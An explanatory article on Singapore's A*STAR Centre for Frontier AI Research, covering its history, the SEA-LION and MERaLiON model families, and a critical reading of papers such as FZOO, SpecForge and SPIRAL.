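# The A*STAR Centre for Frontier AI Research: its work on foundation models and large language models

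## What the centre is, and how it relates to SEA-LION and MERaLiON

The A*STAR Centre for Frontier AI Research (CFAR) is a public research centre in Singapore. It belongs to the Agency for Science, Technology and Research (A*STAR), the country's lead public research agency, and has no connection with the Center for Applied Rationality in California, which uses the same initials. Its researchers mostly publish methods for training large AI models more efficiently, improving their reasoning, or making them safer. Singapore also funds two families of language models that were developed outside CFAR, SEA-LION and MERaLiON. AI Singapore, a national AI programme, builds SEA-LION. A different A*STAR institute developed MERaLiON, though a scientist who leads research on it now heads a group at CFAR.

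A large language model (LLM) reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its parameters are the numbers, usually billions, that turn the tokens so far into a probability for every possible next token. Pretraining sets these parameters. The model predicts each next token in an enormous body of text, and the training software adjusts the parameters to raise the probability p of the token that actually came next (formally, it minimises the average of −log p). Researchers call a model pretrained this broadly a foundation model. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, a scoring rule or a second model scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The developer of an open-weight model has published its parameters, so anyone with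 the hardware can run and adapt it. Ng, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *SEA-LION*, continued the pretraining of existing models on 200 billion tokens and then fine-tuned on 16.8 million instruction pairs.

### History, leaders and aims

A*STAR set up CFAR in 2022 and officially opened it on 7 December that year. At the opening, A*STAR named three research areas. "Artificial general intelligence" meant models that reason in a more human-like way and handle unexpected situations. "Resilient and safe AI" meant models that recover when the data they are used on differ from their training data, which matters for self-driving vehicles and automated diagnosis. "Sustainable AI" meant reducing AI's computing needs and carbon emissions, and using AI to work on environmental problems.

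The headings have changed since. The site menu around A*STAR's *27 Papers Accepted at ICML 2026*, an announcement dated 14 May 2026, still listed five pillars, the original three plus AI for science and the theory of AI and optimisation. A*STAR now lists four:

- Agentic Super Intelligence: autonomous agents that learn, reason and collaborate.
- AI for Transdisciplinary Science: models that help predict complex phenomena across disciplines.
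- Ethical and Trustworthy AI: safe and transparent systems.
- Optimisation in AI: the mathematics of training and decision-making.

Sustainability is no longer a separate pillar, although the centre's researchers still publish on more efficient training. A*STAR describes all of this work as "use-inspired" basic research, meaning fundamental research that starts from a practical need.

Ivor Tsang has directed the centre since it opened. Joey Zhou is deputy director, and Ong Yew Soon, A*STAR's chief AI scientist, is an advisor. All three regularly co-author papers, Tsang most often.

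A*STAR merged its Institute for Infocomm Research (I²R) with its Institute of High Performance Computing to form the Institute of Advanced Intelligence and Computing (IAIC), which began work on 1 July 2026. Earlier projects of both institutes continue under the new name. The merger announcement covers only those two institutes, but current staff profiles also place CFAR at IAIC. As a result, "I²R" on a 2025 paper and "IAIC" on a late 2026 paper can refer to the same team.

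The clearest statement of what CFAR wanted from language models is an essay by its director, *Balancing Privacy and Personalisation are Key to Take Large Language Models* (Tsang, 2024). Two of its three aims were privacy and personalisation. Privacy was a concern because people type confidential material into chatbots, developers may train on it, and a later model may reproduce it for somebody else. Samsung barred its staff from such tools in May 2023 after some of them had uploaded sensitive code. Personalisation would make a company's chatbot sound like the company, or help a model handle the questions of a specialised field. These two aims conflict, since a model can only adapt to users by learning something about them. To address this, CFAR proposed fine-tuning on prompts from the field in question while anonymising what users type.

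The third aim was lower energy use, which Tsang proposed to achieve by training on less data and by adapting existing models efficiently on low-power hardware. The essay sets a direction but reports no experiments. It credits I²R rather than CFAR with the privacy-preserving technology and speech tutoring systems it describes. The two institutes therefore already had different roles in 2024, with I²R supplying products to schools and CFAR working on research questions.

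### SEA-LION

Both national model families, SEA-LION and MERaLiON, belong to the S$70 million National Multimodal LLM Programme. The Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, announced the programme with AI Singapore and A*STAR. AI Singapore launched SEA-LION (Southeast Asian Languages in One Network), the older family, in 2023.

The newest version of SEA-LION is 4.5, which Montalan (2026), a member of the team, announced on 20 May 2026. It comes in two sizes, a 27-billion-parameter model built on Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 and a much smaller one built on Google's Gemma 4. According to AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, the larger model's documentation on the sharing site Hugging Face, that model covers Burmese, Indonesian, Filipino, Malay, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese as well as English. SEA-LION began as a family of text models, but this model also accepts images, an ability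 it inherits from Qwen.

AI Singapore made version 4.5 differently from version 3, using distillation instead of further pretraining. In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a larger "teacher" model gives to each possible next token. This gives the student more information than plain text would, because the teacher's probabilities also show which other tokens are plausible. The teacher was a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, run on AI Singapore's own collection of regional instructions. The team then merged separate versions of the model by combining their parameters. Both the student and the teacher came from Alibaba, and Singapore's contribution was the data, the training run and the testing.

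AI Singapore posts scores for version 4.5 on a leaderboard that it keeps updating, so the previous generation is more useful for a fixed comparison. *Low-Resource Multilingual Understanding on ASEAN Lang*, a page on the benchmark-results site Wizwand, gives the 27-billion-parameter SEA-LION v4 an average of 55.76 over 11 tasks, against 42.84 for Gemma 3 of the same size. That is a large gain from regional training, about 13 points. In the same table, an adaptation method called OPTIMER scored 68.38 when its developers started from plain Gemma 3 and 68.07 when they started from SEA-LION v4, so starting from the regional model gave no advantage on these tasks.

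According to Computer Weekly, AI Singapore said that its Qwen-based SEA-LION v4 led the SEA-HELM leaderboard among open models with fewer than 200 billion parameters. AI Singapore also maintains SEA-HELM. This does not discredit the result, since few others were likely to write careful tests in Filipino and Tamil, but it does mean that AI Singapore knows better than rival developers what the benchmark rewards.

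### MERaLiON

MERaLiON handles speech. I²R developed it and first released it in December 2024, and FutureCIO's *MERaLiON Version 2 unveiled with enhanced multilingual processing and emotional intelligence* describes it as one of two national models under the S$70 million programme. The usual way to let a language model answer spoken questions is to transcribe the audio and pass on the text. Transcription throws away tone, hesitation and the speaker's apparent age. MERaLiON, as A*STAR's *MERaLiON* explains, processes the speech directly to keep those cues. The path from audio to answer runs like this:

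1. The user supplies a single-channel recording and a written instruction, such as a request to translate the speech into Malay. For transcription the developers suggest clips of at most 30 seconds; for other tasks they have tested up to 300 seconds.
2. A speech encoder converts the sound into a long sequence of vectors (lists of numbers). In MERaLiON-2 the encoder comes from Whisper, OpenAI's open-weight speech recogniser.
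3. A small connecting network shortens that sequence and reshapes the vectors to the format the text model uses for its own tokens.
4. The software puts the written instruction into a fixed template with a placeholder for the audio, and swaps the placeholder for the vectors.
5. The text model reads the whole sequence, words and sound together, and writes its answer one token at a time.

SEA-LION was the text model in step 5 only in the first release, whose full name on Hugging Face was MERaLiON-AudioLLM-Whisper-SEA-LION. The MERaLiON team lists Google's Gemma-2-9B-it as the text component of the second version, and the newest general model, MERaLiON-3-10B, also starts from Gemma 2. The change was small in engineering terms, because the SEA-LION model in the first release was an adaptation of Gemma 2, but the two national models no longer share a component developed in Singapore.

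MERaLiON-3-10B works mainly in English (including Singapore English) and Chinese, and supports audio in Malay, Tamil, Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese. The MERaLiON team fine-tuned it on 150,000 hours of speech and other audio. Training took about two and a half days on 128 Nvidia H100 chips, or roughly 7,700 chip-hours, which is tiny beside the cost of pretraining a large model from nothing. The team then compared it with commercial and open rivals on four groups of tasks, with another language model judging the answers. "Contextual paralinguistic" questions are those that depend on how something sounds as well as on the words. The averages, where higher is better, were:

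| Task | MERaLiON-3-10B | Qwen3 Omni | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-4o Audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker's age group | 76.84 | 70.38 | 77.00 | 68.90 |
| Speaker's gender | 92.70 | 95.34 | 81.72 | 40.25 |
| Spoken questions | 59.61 | 58.74 | 59.75 | 57.48 |
| Contextual paralinguistic questions | 57.02 | 54.21 | 54.07 | 54.54 |

The team reports that MERaLiON did best on 31 of 59 benchmarks. Four of those 31 are ties, and MERaLiON has the highest average score in only one of the four benchmark groups. That is the group it was designed for, though, and nearly matching Gemini 3 Flash in two of the others is a respectable result for a 10-billion-parameter model. The detailed scores also show a real weakness for a model meant for regional languages. On one set of Tamil recordings, it identified the speaker's gender correctly 97% of the time when the question was in English, but only 51% of the time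 when the question was in a Southeast Asian language. Qwen3 Omni's accuracy also fell, but only to about 82%.

The evidence for plain transcription is stronger. A*STAR's *MERaLiON-3-3B-ASR* describes a smaller open-weight model that adds Cantonese and Hokkien. Word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in a correct transcript. Compared with its predecessor, which was about three times the size, the new model cut this rate from 35.07% to 7.55% for Thai, from 18.55% to 11.27% for Cantonese and from 59.32% to 46.50% for Hokkien. A version that A*STAR hosts as a service reached 12.52% on Singapore English, compared with 25.97% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 27.34% for GPT-4o. The Hokkien result is still poor, with nearly one error for every two words. GPT-4o also beat both MERaLiON models on two of the six Cantonese test sets. Outsiders cannot fully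 repeat the test on speech that mixes languages mid-sentence, because only one of its 13 datasets is public.

MERaLiON has at least one large customer. Cher (2026), in *UOB to deploy A*Star AI model Meralion for customer interactions*, reported on 18 November that the Singaporean bank UOB would give a MERaLiON-based tool to its relationship managers in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Vietnam. The tool interprets customers' questions across languages and accents, then prompts the manager with product details and risk disclosures. Keeping a person between the model and the customer seems wise, because the developers of MERaLiON-3 warn that they have not specifically aligned it for safety and leave that work to whoever deploys it. SEA-LION v4.5 carries much the same warning. UOB announced the tool before rolling it out, so the announcement is evidence of demand but not of how well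 the tool performs.

### Is there a case for public regional models?

Supporters argue that global models neglect the region's languages. In a talk that the Thai technology investor SCB 10X wrote up in *Building Multilingual LLM for Southeast Asia*, William Tjhi of AI Singapore presented SEA-LION as an answer to global models whose training data is nearly 95% English. The potential audience is large, with about 450 million people mainly using MERaLiON's languages day to day, according to Singapore's Minister Teo in GovInsider's *Singapore launches upgraded version of Southeast Asia’s LLM MERaLiON*. The Eco-Business opinion piece *For Southeast Asia, the AI race is about access, not supremacy* argues that the region should care less about which great power builds the best model than about whether AI stays affordable, locally relevant and continuously available.

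Named opponents of the spending are hard to find, so the case against it has to come from facts about the market. One is that SEA-LION depends on other developers' models. Ho (2026), in *Alibaba and Huawei muscle into Singapore's AI market*, summed up its recent history as a swap of Meta's Llama for Alibaba's Qwen. AI Singapore's *SEA-LION v4* collection also includes models built on Gemma and on the Swiss model Apertus, but every model in it starts from somebody else's pretraining. Another is that companies now do similar work at their own expense. Yeo (2026), in *GoTo makes its Indonesian-language AI available to the public*, reported that the Indonesian technology group GoTo had released a free model for Indonesian and four regional languages, with commercial use allowed. JTC's *Sea establishes AI Centre of Excellence in Singapore* mentions a larger model, the internet company Sea's in-house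 Compass Max v3.5, which has 245 billion parameters and is for Southeast Asian languages and e-commerce.

Dependence on Alibaba's models is less of a problem than critics of "sovereign AI" suggest, at least in the short run, because the weights AI Singapore has already downloaded will keep working whatever Alibaba does next. Singapore does not control whether the next generation will be open, however. Competition from companies is a harder objection to answer. GoTo and Sea will serve the profitable languages, so the case for public money is strongest where the market is small, in Hokkien, Singapore English and conversation that switches language mid-sentence. MERaLiON's measured lead is also widest in those areas. The case for SEA-LION is weaker on present numbers, and its own team makes modest claims for it. In GovInsider's *What Singapore’s SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language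 AI*, Mark Pereira of AI Singapore said it would not be a single solution for everything and described it as a layer that gives global models regional nuance.

### CFAR's links to the models, and what counts as a CFAR paper

The strongest link between CFAR and either model is Nancy F. Chen. She worked at I²R in January 2024, when Tsang's essay described her team's tutoring system. Her current A*STAR staff profile, *Nancy F. Chen*, lists her as a group head at CFAR, within IAIC, where she runs the Multimodal Generative AI group. It also credits her with leading research efforts for MERaLiON and with several grants under the national programme.

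The documentation for MERaLiON-3-10B and SEA-LION v4.5 mentions no CFAR methods. The MERaLiON team cites several papers that Chen co-wrote, including one on AudioBench, a set of tests for models that take audio, but presents MERaLiON as I²R's work. One possible exception is SpecDecoder, a companion to SEA-LION v4.5 listed on the Hugging Face profile of Jian Gang Ngui, a SEA-LION developer. The name suggests a small model that drafts tokens for the large one to check, and Tsang is a co-author of SpecForge, a tool for training such models. It is not documented whether AI Singapore used SpecForge.

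Chen's arrival on CFAR's publication lists also raised the centre's apparent output. A*STAR's count of the centre's accepted papers rose from 16 to 17 at ICLR 2026 and from 27 to 28 at ICML 2026, both leading machine-learning conferences, and from 4 to 7 at ACL 2026, the main conference on language processing. The additional papers all carry Chen's name, and they include research on cultural values. They would have existed anyway, but A*STAR now counts them under CFAR.

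A*STAR has since announced 12 papers at EMNLP and 11 at NeurIPS for 2026. The totals also need careful reading because most of the papers are collaborations, so they don't show how much CFAR produces on its own. FZOO, a method for more efficient fine-tuning, has seven authors, and A*STAR identifies only the last, Tsang, with CFAR. A paper can also be listed when its only links to CFAR are current students, former students or former researchers, whom the lists mark with asterisks. WaterDrum, on removing data from models, has ten authors, including one current student and one former researcher but no current CFAR scientist.

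The first author is a better guide to where a paper comes from, because in machine learning that person has usually done the largest share of the work. Of the 17 first authors on the ICLR list, two are current CFAR scientists, five are current students of the centre and four are former students. The other six have no marked connection with it. A "CFAR paper" is therefore a paper with at least one author who is or was at the centre, and credit for a particular method should go to the people named on the paper.

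## Cheaper fine-tuning and faster output: FZOO and SpecForge

FZOO is a method for fine-tuning a language model that uses about as much memory as running the model. SpecForge is software for training small helper models that let a large model generate text faster. Tsang co-wrote the papers on both. The work fits the centre's aim of lower energy use, although the papers report memory and time rather than energy.

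### Fine-tuning without a backward pass

Ordinary fine-tuning repeats three steps. In the forward pass, the software runs a batch of examples through the model and computes the loss, a number that is high when the model gives the right answers a low probability. In the backward pass, it works back through the layers to find the gradient, which measures how much a slight increase in each individual parameter would change the loss. An optimiser, usually Adam, then uses the gradient to adjust the parameters and lower the loss.

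The backward pass needs the intermediate results of every layer (the activations), so the software has to store them all, whereas it can discard them as it goes when it only runs a model. The gradient adds another number per parameter, and Adam adds two more, running averages that set the size of its steps. For OPT-30B, a 30-billion-parameter model from Meta, the parameters and the three extra numbers for each take up 480 GB at four bytes per number, before any activations. Dang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *FZOO*, report a total of 633 GB, spread over eight Nvidia A100 chips, compared with 58 GB for running the model. The 633 GB assumes one example at a time and no gradient checkpointing, a common technique that lowers the total by recomputing activations instead of storing them, but doesn't reduce the 480 GB.

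MeZO, a 2023 method by Malladi and colleagues, fine-tunes a model without the backward pass. It draws a random vector z with one entry per parameter and measures the loss twice, once with the parameters shifted by a tiny amount ε along z and once with them shifted by ε the other way. The difference between the two losses, divided by 2ε, is the slope of the loss along z, and MeZO moves the parameters downhill along z in proportion to that slope. It regenerates z from a random seed instead of storing it. Researchers call such methods zeroth-order because they use only loss values, not gradients. The drawback is that each step explores one random direction out of hundreds of millions. On RoBERTa-large, a 350-million-parameter text model, MeZO converges about 20 times more slowly than Adam.

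FZOO tries several directions per step and adjusts the step size. With θ for the parameters, one step runs like this:

1. Measure the loss l₀ on a batch of examples.
2. Draw N random vectors u₁ to u_N, normally eight, in which every entry is +1 or −1.
3. Measure the loss lᵢ at θ + εuᵢ for each vector.
4. Estimate the gradient as g = (1/εN) Σ (lᵢ − l₀)uᵢ.
5. Compute σ, the standard deviation of the N perturbed losses.
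6. Replace θ with θ − ηg/σ, where η is a fixed learning rate.

The differences in step 4 are one-sided, meaning they all use the same base loss, so eight directions take nine forward passes instead of sixteen. The plus-or-minus-one entries also save time because the chip can add or subtract instead of multiplying, and it can process the perturbed copies together. This made a training step 1.8 to 1.9 times faster than running the passes one after another.

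Suppose that N is four, the base loss is 2.000 and the perturbed losses are 2.003, 1.998, 2.001 and 1.996. The differences are +0.003, −0.002, +0.001 and −0.004, so g = (0.003u₁ − 0.002u₂ + 0.001u₃ − 0.004u₄)/4ε. Subtracting g moves the parameters away from u₁ and u₃, which raised the loss, and towards u₂ and u₄, which lowered it. The standard deviation σ is about 0.0031. If the loss surface were twice as steep, the differences would double, and so would g and σ, leaving g/σ unchanged. MeZO, with its fixed learning rate, would take a step twice as long.

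Dang and colleagues prove that, for small ε, σ² is on average ε² times the squared length of the true gradient. Dividing by σ therefore has roughly the same effect as dividing by the gradient's length, but doesn't require computing the gradient. They also show that the squared length of the estimate g averages (N + d − 1)/N times that of the true gradient, where d is the number of parameters. For RoBERTa-large with N = 8 directions, that factor is about 44 million, and nearly all of the estimate's squared length is noise. Fine-tuning still works, probably because relatively few directions affect the loss much. Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give the same explanation in *GRZO*.

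### How good is FZOO?

Dang and colleagues tested FZOO on 11 tasks, including sentiment classification, multiple choice and question answering, with models of up to 66 billion parameters. They report that FZOO was on average 3% more accurate than MeZO and used a third as many forward passes. Their ICLR 2026 poster adds scores for Adam on three larger models, each fine-tuned on 1,000 examples. The RoBERTa-large scores come from training on 16 examples per class.

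| Average accuracy or F1 | MeZO | FZOO | Ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large (6 tasks) | 67.4 | 71.4 | 74.9 as printed |
| Phi-2, 2.7 billion parameters (11 tasks) | 70.7 | 73.0 | 71.2 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion (11 tasks) | 75.4 | 77.2 | 81.6 |
| OPT-13B (11 tasks) | 68.8 | 70.7 | 74.0 |

The 74.9 average for ordinary fine-tuning looks like an arithmetic error, since the six scores average 73.1. The paper's table for 512 examples per class repeats the same six scores, which are very unlikely to be right with 32 times as much training data. FZOO's apparent win over ordinary fine-tuning in that table, 81.4 to 73.1, is therefore best ignored.

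On RoBERTa-large, FZOO leads MeZO by 4.0 percentage points, 71.4 to 67.4. The abstract lists this as "+5.6%", which is the lead divided by FZOO's own score. The body of the paper gives 5.9%, which is the lead divided by MeZO's score, the normal way to express an improvement. On the three larger models, the lead averages 2.0 points.

The "Adam-scale speed" in the paper's title refers to how fast the training loss falls, not to the accuracy of the finished model. On Llama 3, FZOO ended 4.4 points behind Adam, and on one small language-inference test, CB, it scored 69.6 against Adam's 94.6, no better than MeZO. Phi-2 is the exception, perhaps because Adam overfitted the 1,000 examples.

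Even the speed claim holds best for RoBERTa-large. There FZOO needed 18 times fewer forward passes than MeZO, close to Adam's factor of about 20 if one backward pass counts as three forward passes. On single tasks, the paper reports speed-ups over MeZO of 10 times with Phi-2, 9 times with OPT-13B and 8 times with Llama 3, but it measures these in steps, and FZOO's steps take longer. On OPT-1.3B, the largest model with published timings, a step took 0.58 seconds with Adam, 0.72 with MeZO and 1.66 with FZOO. If the ratio between FZOO's and MeZO's step times were the same on Llama 3, eight times fewer steps would make training about 3.5 times faster than with MeZO, which is a useful gain but well short of Adam. In its conference list, A*STAR more carefully describes the speed as "within the same order of magnitude as Adam".

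FZOO's most solid result is its memory saving. It fine-tunes OPT-30B in 58 GB of memory on a single A100, and OPT-66B on two A100s instead of sixteen. It can also train directly on scores that have no usable gradient. When Dang and colleagues used F1, a measure of overlap with the correct answer, as the training objective, FZOO averaged 74.4 across five sizes of OPT, compared with 70.5 for MeZO.

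Tan and colleagues, at the University of California, Santa Barbara, later ran FZOO on nine of the same tasks. It beat MeZO by 1.0 point on Llama 3, half its lead on those tasks in the original scores, and by 2.1 points on OPT-13B. Their own method, GRZO, averaged 78.6 on Llama 3 against FZOO's 76.5. It gives each example in the batch its own perturbation, so with a batch of 16 it tries 16 directions in two forward passes. Tan and colleagues had an interest in beating FZOO, but their results for methods with a backward pass matter more. Adam averaged 84.7, and LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters unchanged, averaged 80.6. LoRA is probably the better choice for anyone with enough memory to use it, and FZOO makes sense when the hardware can run the model but has little memory to spare.

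Reinforcement learning may be harder for methods of this kind. *Trust the Direction, Search the Step* (2026) adapted MeZO to reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and in two settings accuracy fell to zero in all three runs. FZOO might have the same problem, but the cause is uncertain and the result comes from one adaptation of MeZO, not from a test of FZOO.

Tsang is FZOO's only author from CFAR. Five of the other six, including all the lead authors, are at Xi'an Jiaotong University. Tsang had already worked with several of them on HiZOO, which averages 70.9 on the RoBERTa-large tasks but needs twice the memory.

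### Speculative decoding and SpecForge

A model generates text slowly because it produces one token at a time, and for every token the chip has to read all the parameters from memory. Reading takes longer than the arithmetic, which leaves computing power idle. Speculative decoding uses this spare power. A small draft model generates the next few tokens, say four. The large target model processes all four in a single forward pass, which gives its own probabilities at each position, and the software accepts or rejects the drafted tokens in order. At the first rejection, it substitutes another token and discards the rest of the draft. If it accepts all four, the same pass supplies a fifth.

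An acceptance rule keeps the output distribution the same as it would be without the draft model, so a poor draft model slows generation but doesn't reduce quality. If the draft model gives a token probability q and the target model gives it p, the software accepts the token with probability p/q, or always if p is at least q. After a rejection, it draws a replacement from the tokens to which the target gave a higher probability than the draft model did, in proportion to the difference. Suppose the only possible words are "cat" and "dog". The draft model gives them probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, while the target gives them 0.45 and 0.55. The draft model proposes "cat" 60% of the time and the software accepts three quarters of those proposals, so "cat" is the output 45% of the time. The rejected 15% become "dog", which, added to the 40% that the draft model proposed itself, brings "dog" to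 55%.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecForge*, give the standard formula for the speed-up:

S = (1 − α^(γ+1)) / ((1 − α)(1 + γc))

Here α is the chance that the target accepts a drafted token, γ is the number of tokens drafted, and c is the time the draft model takes for one pass, as a fraction of the target's. With α = 0.8, γ = 4 and c = 0.05, each cycle yields (1 − 0.8⁵)/0.2 = 3.36 tokens in the time of 1 + 4 × 0.05 = 1.2 target passes, so output is about 2.8 times faster. Drafting eight tokens would raise this only to 3.1, because later tokens are less likely to be accepted. A worse draft model has a larger effect, reducing the speedup to 1.9 when α = 0.6 and γ = 4.

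The formula assumes that checking five positions takes no longer than producing one token. This is roughly true on a quiet server, but on a busy one, other users' requests already use the chip's full capacity, and each rejected token wastes computation those requests could have used. If the check took twice as long as a normal pass, the 2.8 in the example would drop to about 1.5. If it took five times as long, speculative decoding would slow the server down. Li and colleagues tested with only 8 or 16 simultaneous requests, so their results apply to light loads.

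Good draft models are scarce, and SpecForge is meant to make them easier to train. It supports EAGLE-3, a widely used design in which the draft model is often a single layer that takes the target's internal states as input. During training, the target stays frozen and only processes text to supply those states, while the draft model, typically 3–5% of the target's size, learns to predict several tokens ahead. Earlier software treated the pair as one model and split both across chips in the same way, so with a large target, each chip constantly had to collect pieces of the target's parameters from the others.

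SpecForge handles the target model and the draft model separately. The target runs on SGLang, an open-source program for running models quickly, which divides the work within each layer among the chips. The draft model trains under a simpler scheme suited to its size. On eight Nvidia H200 chips, this multiplied training speed by 1.39 for Llama 3.3-70B and by 9.99 for the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3, from about 2,000 tokens per second to 20,000 (the abstract rounds down to 9.9). Training was 2.01 times faster for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, so the gain doesn't simply grow with model size. A redesigned attention calculation also cut the peak memory used for attention by 93.5% on sequences of 4,096 tokens.

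Li and colleagues used SpecForge to train SpecBundle, a free collection of draft models for Llama, Qwen, Kimi and others. Speedups in output ranged from 1.16 times, for Ling-Flash-V2 on financial questions, to 4.48 times, for Llama 4 Scout on programming problems. The team tried several drafting configurations and reported only the fastest. SpecBundle did clearly better than existing draft models on mathematics and code but slightly worse on general conversation with two Llama models.

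The training data seems to explain much of this. A draft model for Llama 3.1 trained on 320,000 conversations averaged 2.82 accepted tokens per cycle on a mathematics test. With 1.4 million conversations, it averaged 3.48, and output was 1.17 times faster than with the smaller set. The larger set also contains more mathematics and code, so the improvement isn't due to quantity alone. Having the target model rewrite the answers in the training set increased output speed by a further 5.3% on average.

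CFAR has a larger share in SpecForge than in FZOO. A*STAR lists the first author, Shenggui Li, as a current CFAR student. Li and the corresponding author are also at Nanyang Technological University, and most of the other authors belong to the SpecForge open-source team. CFAR has continued this work with DySD, listed in its *12 Papers Accepted at EMNLP 2026* (2026), which updates the draft model when the target model changes and speeds up output by 1.6 to 2.0 times.

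### Dividing an annotation budget

FZOO and SpecForge save computing, but the examples used in fine-tuning often cost more than the computing does. In *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026) estimate that human annotation costs $0.50 to $1 per example, while the computing to train on an example costs a few hundredths of a cent at most. They asked how to divide a fixed number of examples between supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates good answers, and the reinforcement learning that follows. For reinforcement learning, they mostly used pairs of better and worse answers, and in some runs a reward for each answer the model produced.

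The team trained Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 models of up to 14 billion parameters on mathematics, instruction following, summarisation and helpfulness. Budgets went up to 15,000 examples, and the main analysis covers those of 5,000 or more. The team allocated 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of each budget to supervised fine-tuning. They called a split near-optimal if its score was within a set tolerance of the best. At a 10% tolerance, the near-optimal range covered 55–75% of possible splits on most tasks.

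The range found on a small model usually carried over to a larger one, so it may be enough to test the five splits on the smallest model in a family and use the middle of its near-optimal range. In the team's own runs, this choice kept the larger model within 5% of its best score in 94.3% of cases, and within 10% in 97.1%.

A 10% tolerance is generous, however. By that standard, MeZO, FZOO and Adam would all count as near-optimal on Llama 3, although Adam is 6.2 points ahead of MeZO. The 5% result is more useful. The study also trained and tested on the same kind of data, and most configurations had a single run. The advice not to skip supervised fine-tuning is firmer, because the split without it did consistently worse than the others when the team varied annotation costs on the mathematics task.

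The study's first author, Jingtan Wang, is a CFAR student who is also at the National University of Singapore. Co-authors Zhengyuan Liu and Nancy Chen are also from the centre. Singapore's National Large Language Models Funding Initiative partly funded the work.

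## Reasoning and images: SPIRAL, BARREL and Patch-as-Decodable-Token

SPIRAL avoids the expense of human-written training examples by having a language model play simple text games against itself. BARREL trains reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, to output "I don't know" when they lack the answer. Patch-as-Decodable-Token (PaDT) lets a model that processes images point to parts of a picture instead of writing coordinates. All three papers appeared at ICLR 2026.

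### SPIRAL: learning from games

Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually needs problems with known answers, whereas a game produces its own score. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, used three two-player games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a three-card game of betting and bluffing) and Simple Negotiation, in which players trade resources that they value differently. All three are zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss. Training repeats this loop:

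1. The software picks a game and gives the model the state of play and its role, first or second player.
2. The model writes its reasoning and then a move. The software updates the game and passes the turn to the other player, which is the same model with a different prompt.
3. At the end, the winner gets a reward of +1 and the loser −1, or both get 0 for a draw.
4. Training makes the winner's text more likely, including the reasoning, and the loser's text less likely.

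Both players share one set of parameters, so the opponent improves whenever the learner does. Throughout training, the model won only 51–52% of games against a copy of itself from 16 steps earlier. A model trained against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, went from winning no games to winning 62.5%, so its task kept getting easier.

Some roles are easier than others. The first player in tic-tac-toe has an advantage, so winning from that position is weaker evidence of good reasoning. Role-conditioned advantage estimation (RAE) corrects for this with a running average of rewards, b, for each role in each game. After a game with reward R, it updates the average and computes an "advantage" A, which sets how strongly training reinforces the player's text:

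b ← 0.95b + 0.05R, then A = R − b

Suppose the average is +0.40 for the first player and −0.40 for the second. If the first player wins, its average rises to 0.43 and its advantage is 1 − 0.43 = 0.57, while the second player's is −0.57. If the second player wins, the averages move to +0.33 and −0.33, and the advantages are −1.33 for the first player and +1.33 for the second. The unexpected result therefore has more than twice the effect of the expected one. A single average for both roles would stay near zero because the two rewards always cancel out, so it would achieve nothing.

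When Liu and colleagues removed the separate baselines, the model's reasoning before each move shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and its accuracy on mathematics fell from 35% to 12% at around step 150. With the baselines, the reasoning settled at 1,300–1,500 characters and benchmark scores kept rising.

The games come from TextArena, an open-source collection that Guertler, Cheng and colleagues introduced with 74 games in *TextArena* (2025). By August 2026 it had more than 100, according to *Skill Issue* (2026). The games share one interface, in which the model receives a text description and returns a text move, so one training program can run them all. Guertler and colleagues had already suggested self-play as a source of almost unlimited training data.

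CFAR's role is clearest in TextArena, whose first author, Leon Guertler, and last author, Cheston Tan, were both at the centre. Guertler is also one of SPIRAL's four joint first authors, and Tan is a co-author. Their SPIRAL co-authors work mainly at the National University of Singapore, Northeastern University, Sea AI Lab and the University of Washington. A*STAR now lists Guertler as a former researcher.

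### Does skill at games transfer to mathematics?

Liu and colleagues tested the models on six sets of mathematics problems and two broader tests, GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and MMLU-Pro (many subjects). They compared SPIRAL with supervised fine-tuning on 25,000 winning games played by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. "Base" models have not been trained to follow instructions.

| Average over eight benchmarks | Before | Fine-tuned on expert games | SPIRAL |
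|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

SPIRAL's advertised gain of "up to 10%" is in percentage points, and only the two Qwen base models reach it. Three random seeds on the 4B model averaged 44.5 with a spread of 0.5, so the gain isn't due to a lucky run. Doubling the number of expert games didn't help the fine-tuned version catch up.

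Liu and colleagues attribute the gains to reasoning habits that carry over from games. They had GPT-4.1 label the reasoning in 290 poker games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions, while expected-value calculation appeared in 78% of the games and 28% of the solutions. Liu and colleagues call these figures transfer rates, but they only measure how common each habit was in the two settings. Case-by-case analysis is a normal way to solve a mathematics problem, and a model could have learned it in pretraining.

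Part of the gain probably comes from learning to give a usable answer. At the start of training, games averaged 1.7 moves. Winning tic-tac-toe takes at least five, so many games must have ended with an invalid move. By step 128 the average was 7.6. Models that could already follow instructions gained much less: 2.0 points for Llama, 1.4 for the DeepSeek model and 1.0 for Qwen3-4B-Instruct (the paper's printed averages imply 1.8, but the individual scores don't support that). Ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics problems took Qwen3-4B-Base to 46.0, and SPIRAL training afterwards raised it to 48.1. A reasonable estimate is therefore that these games add one or two points to a model that already answers properly.

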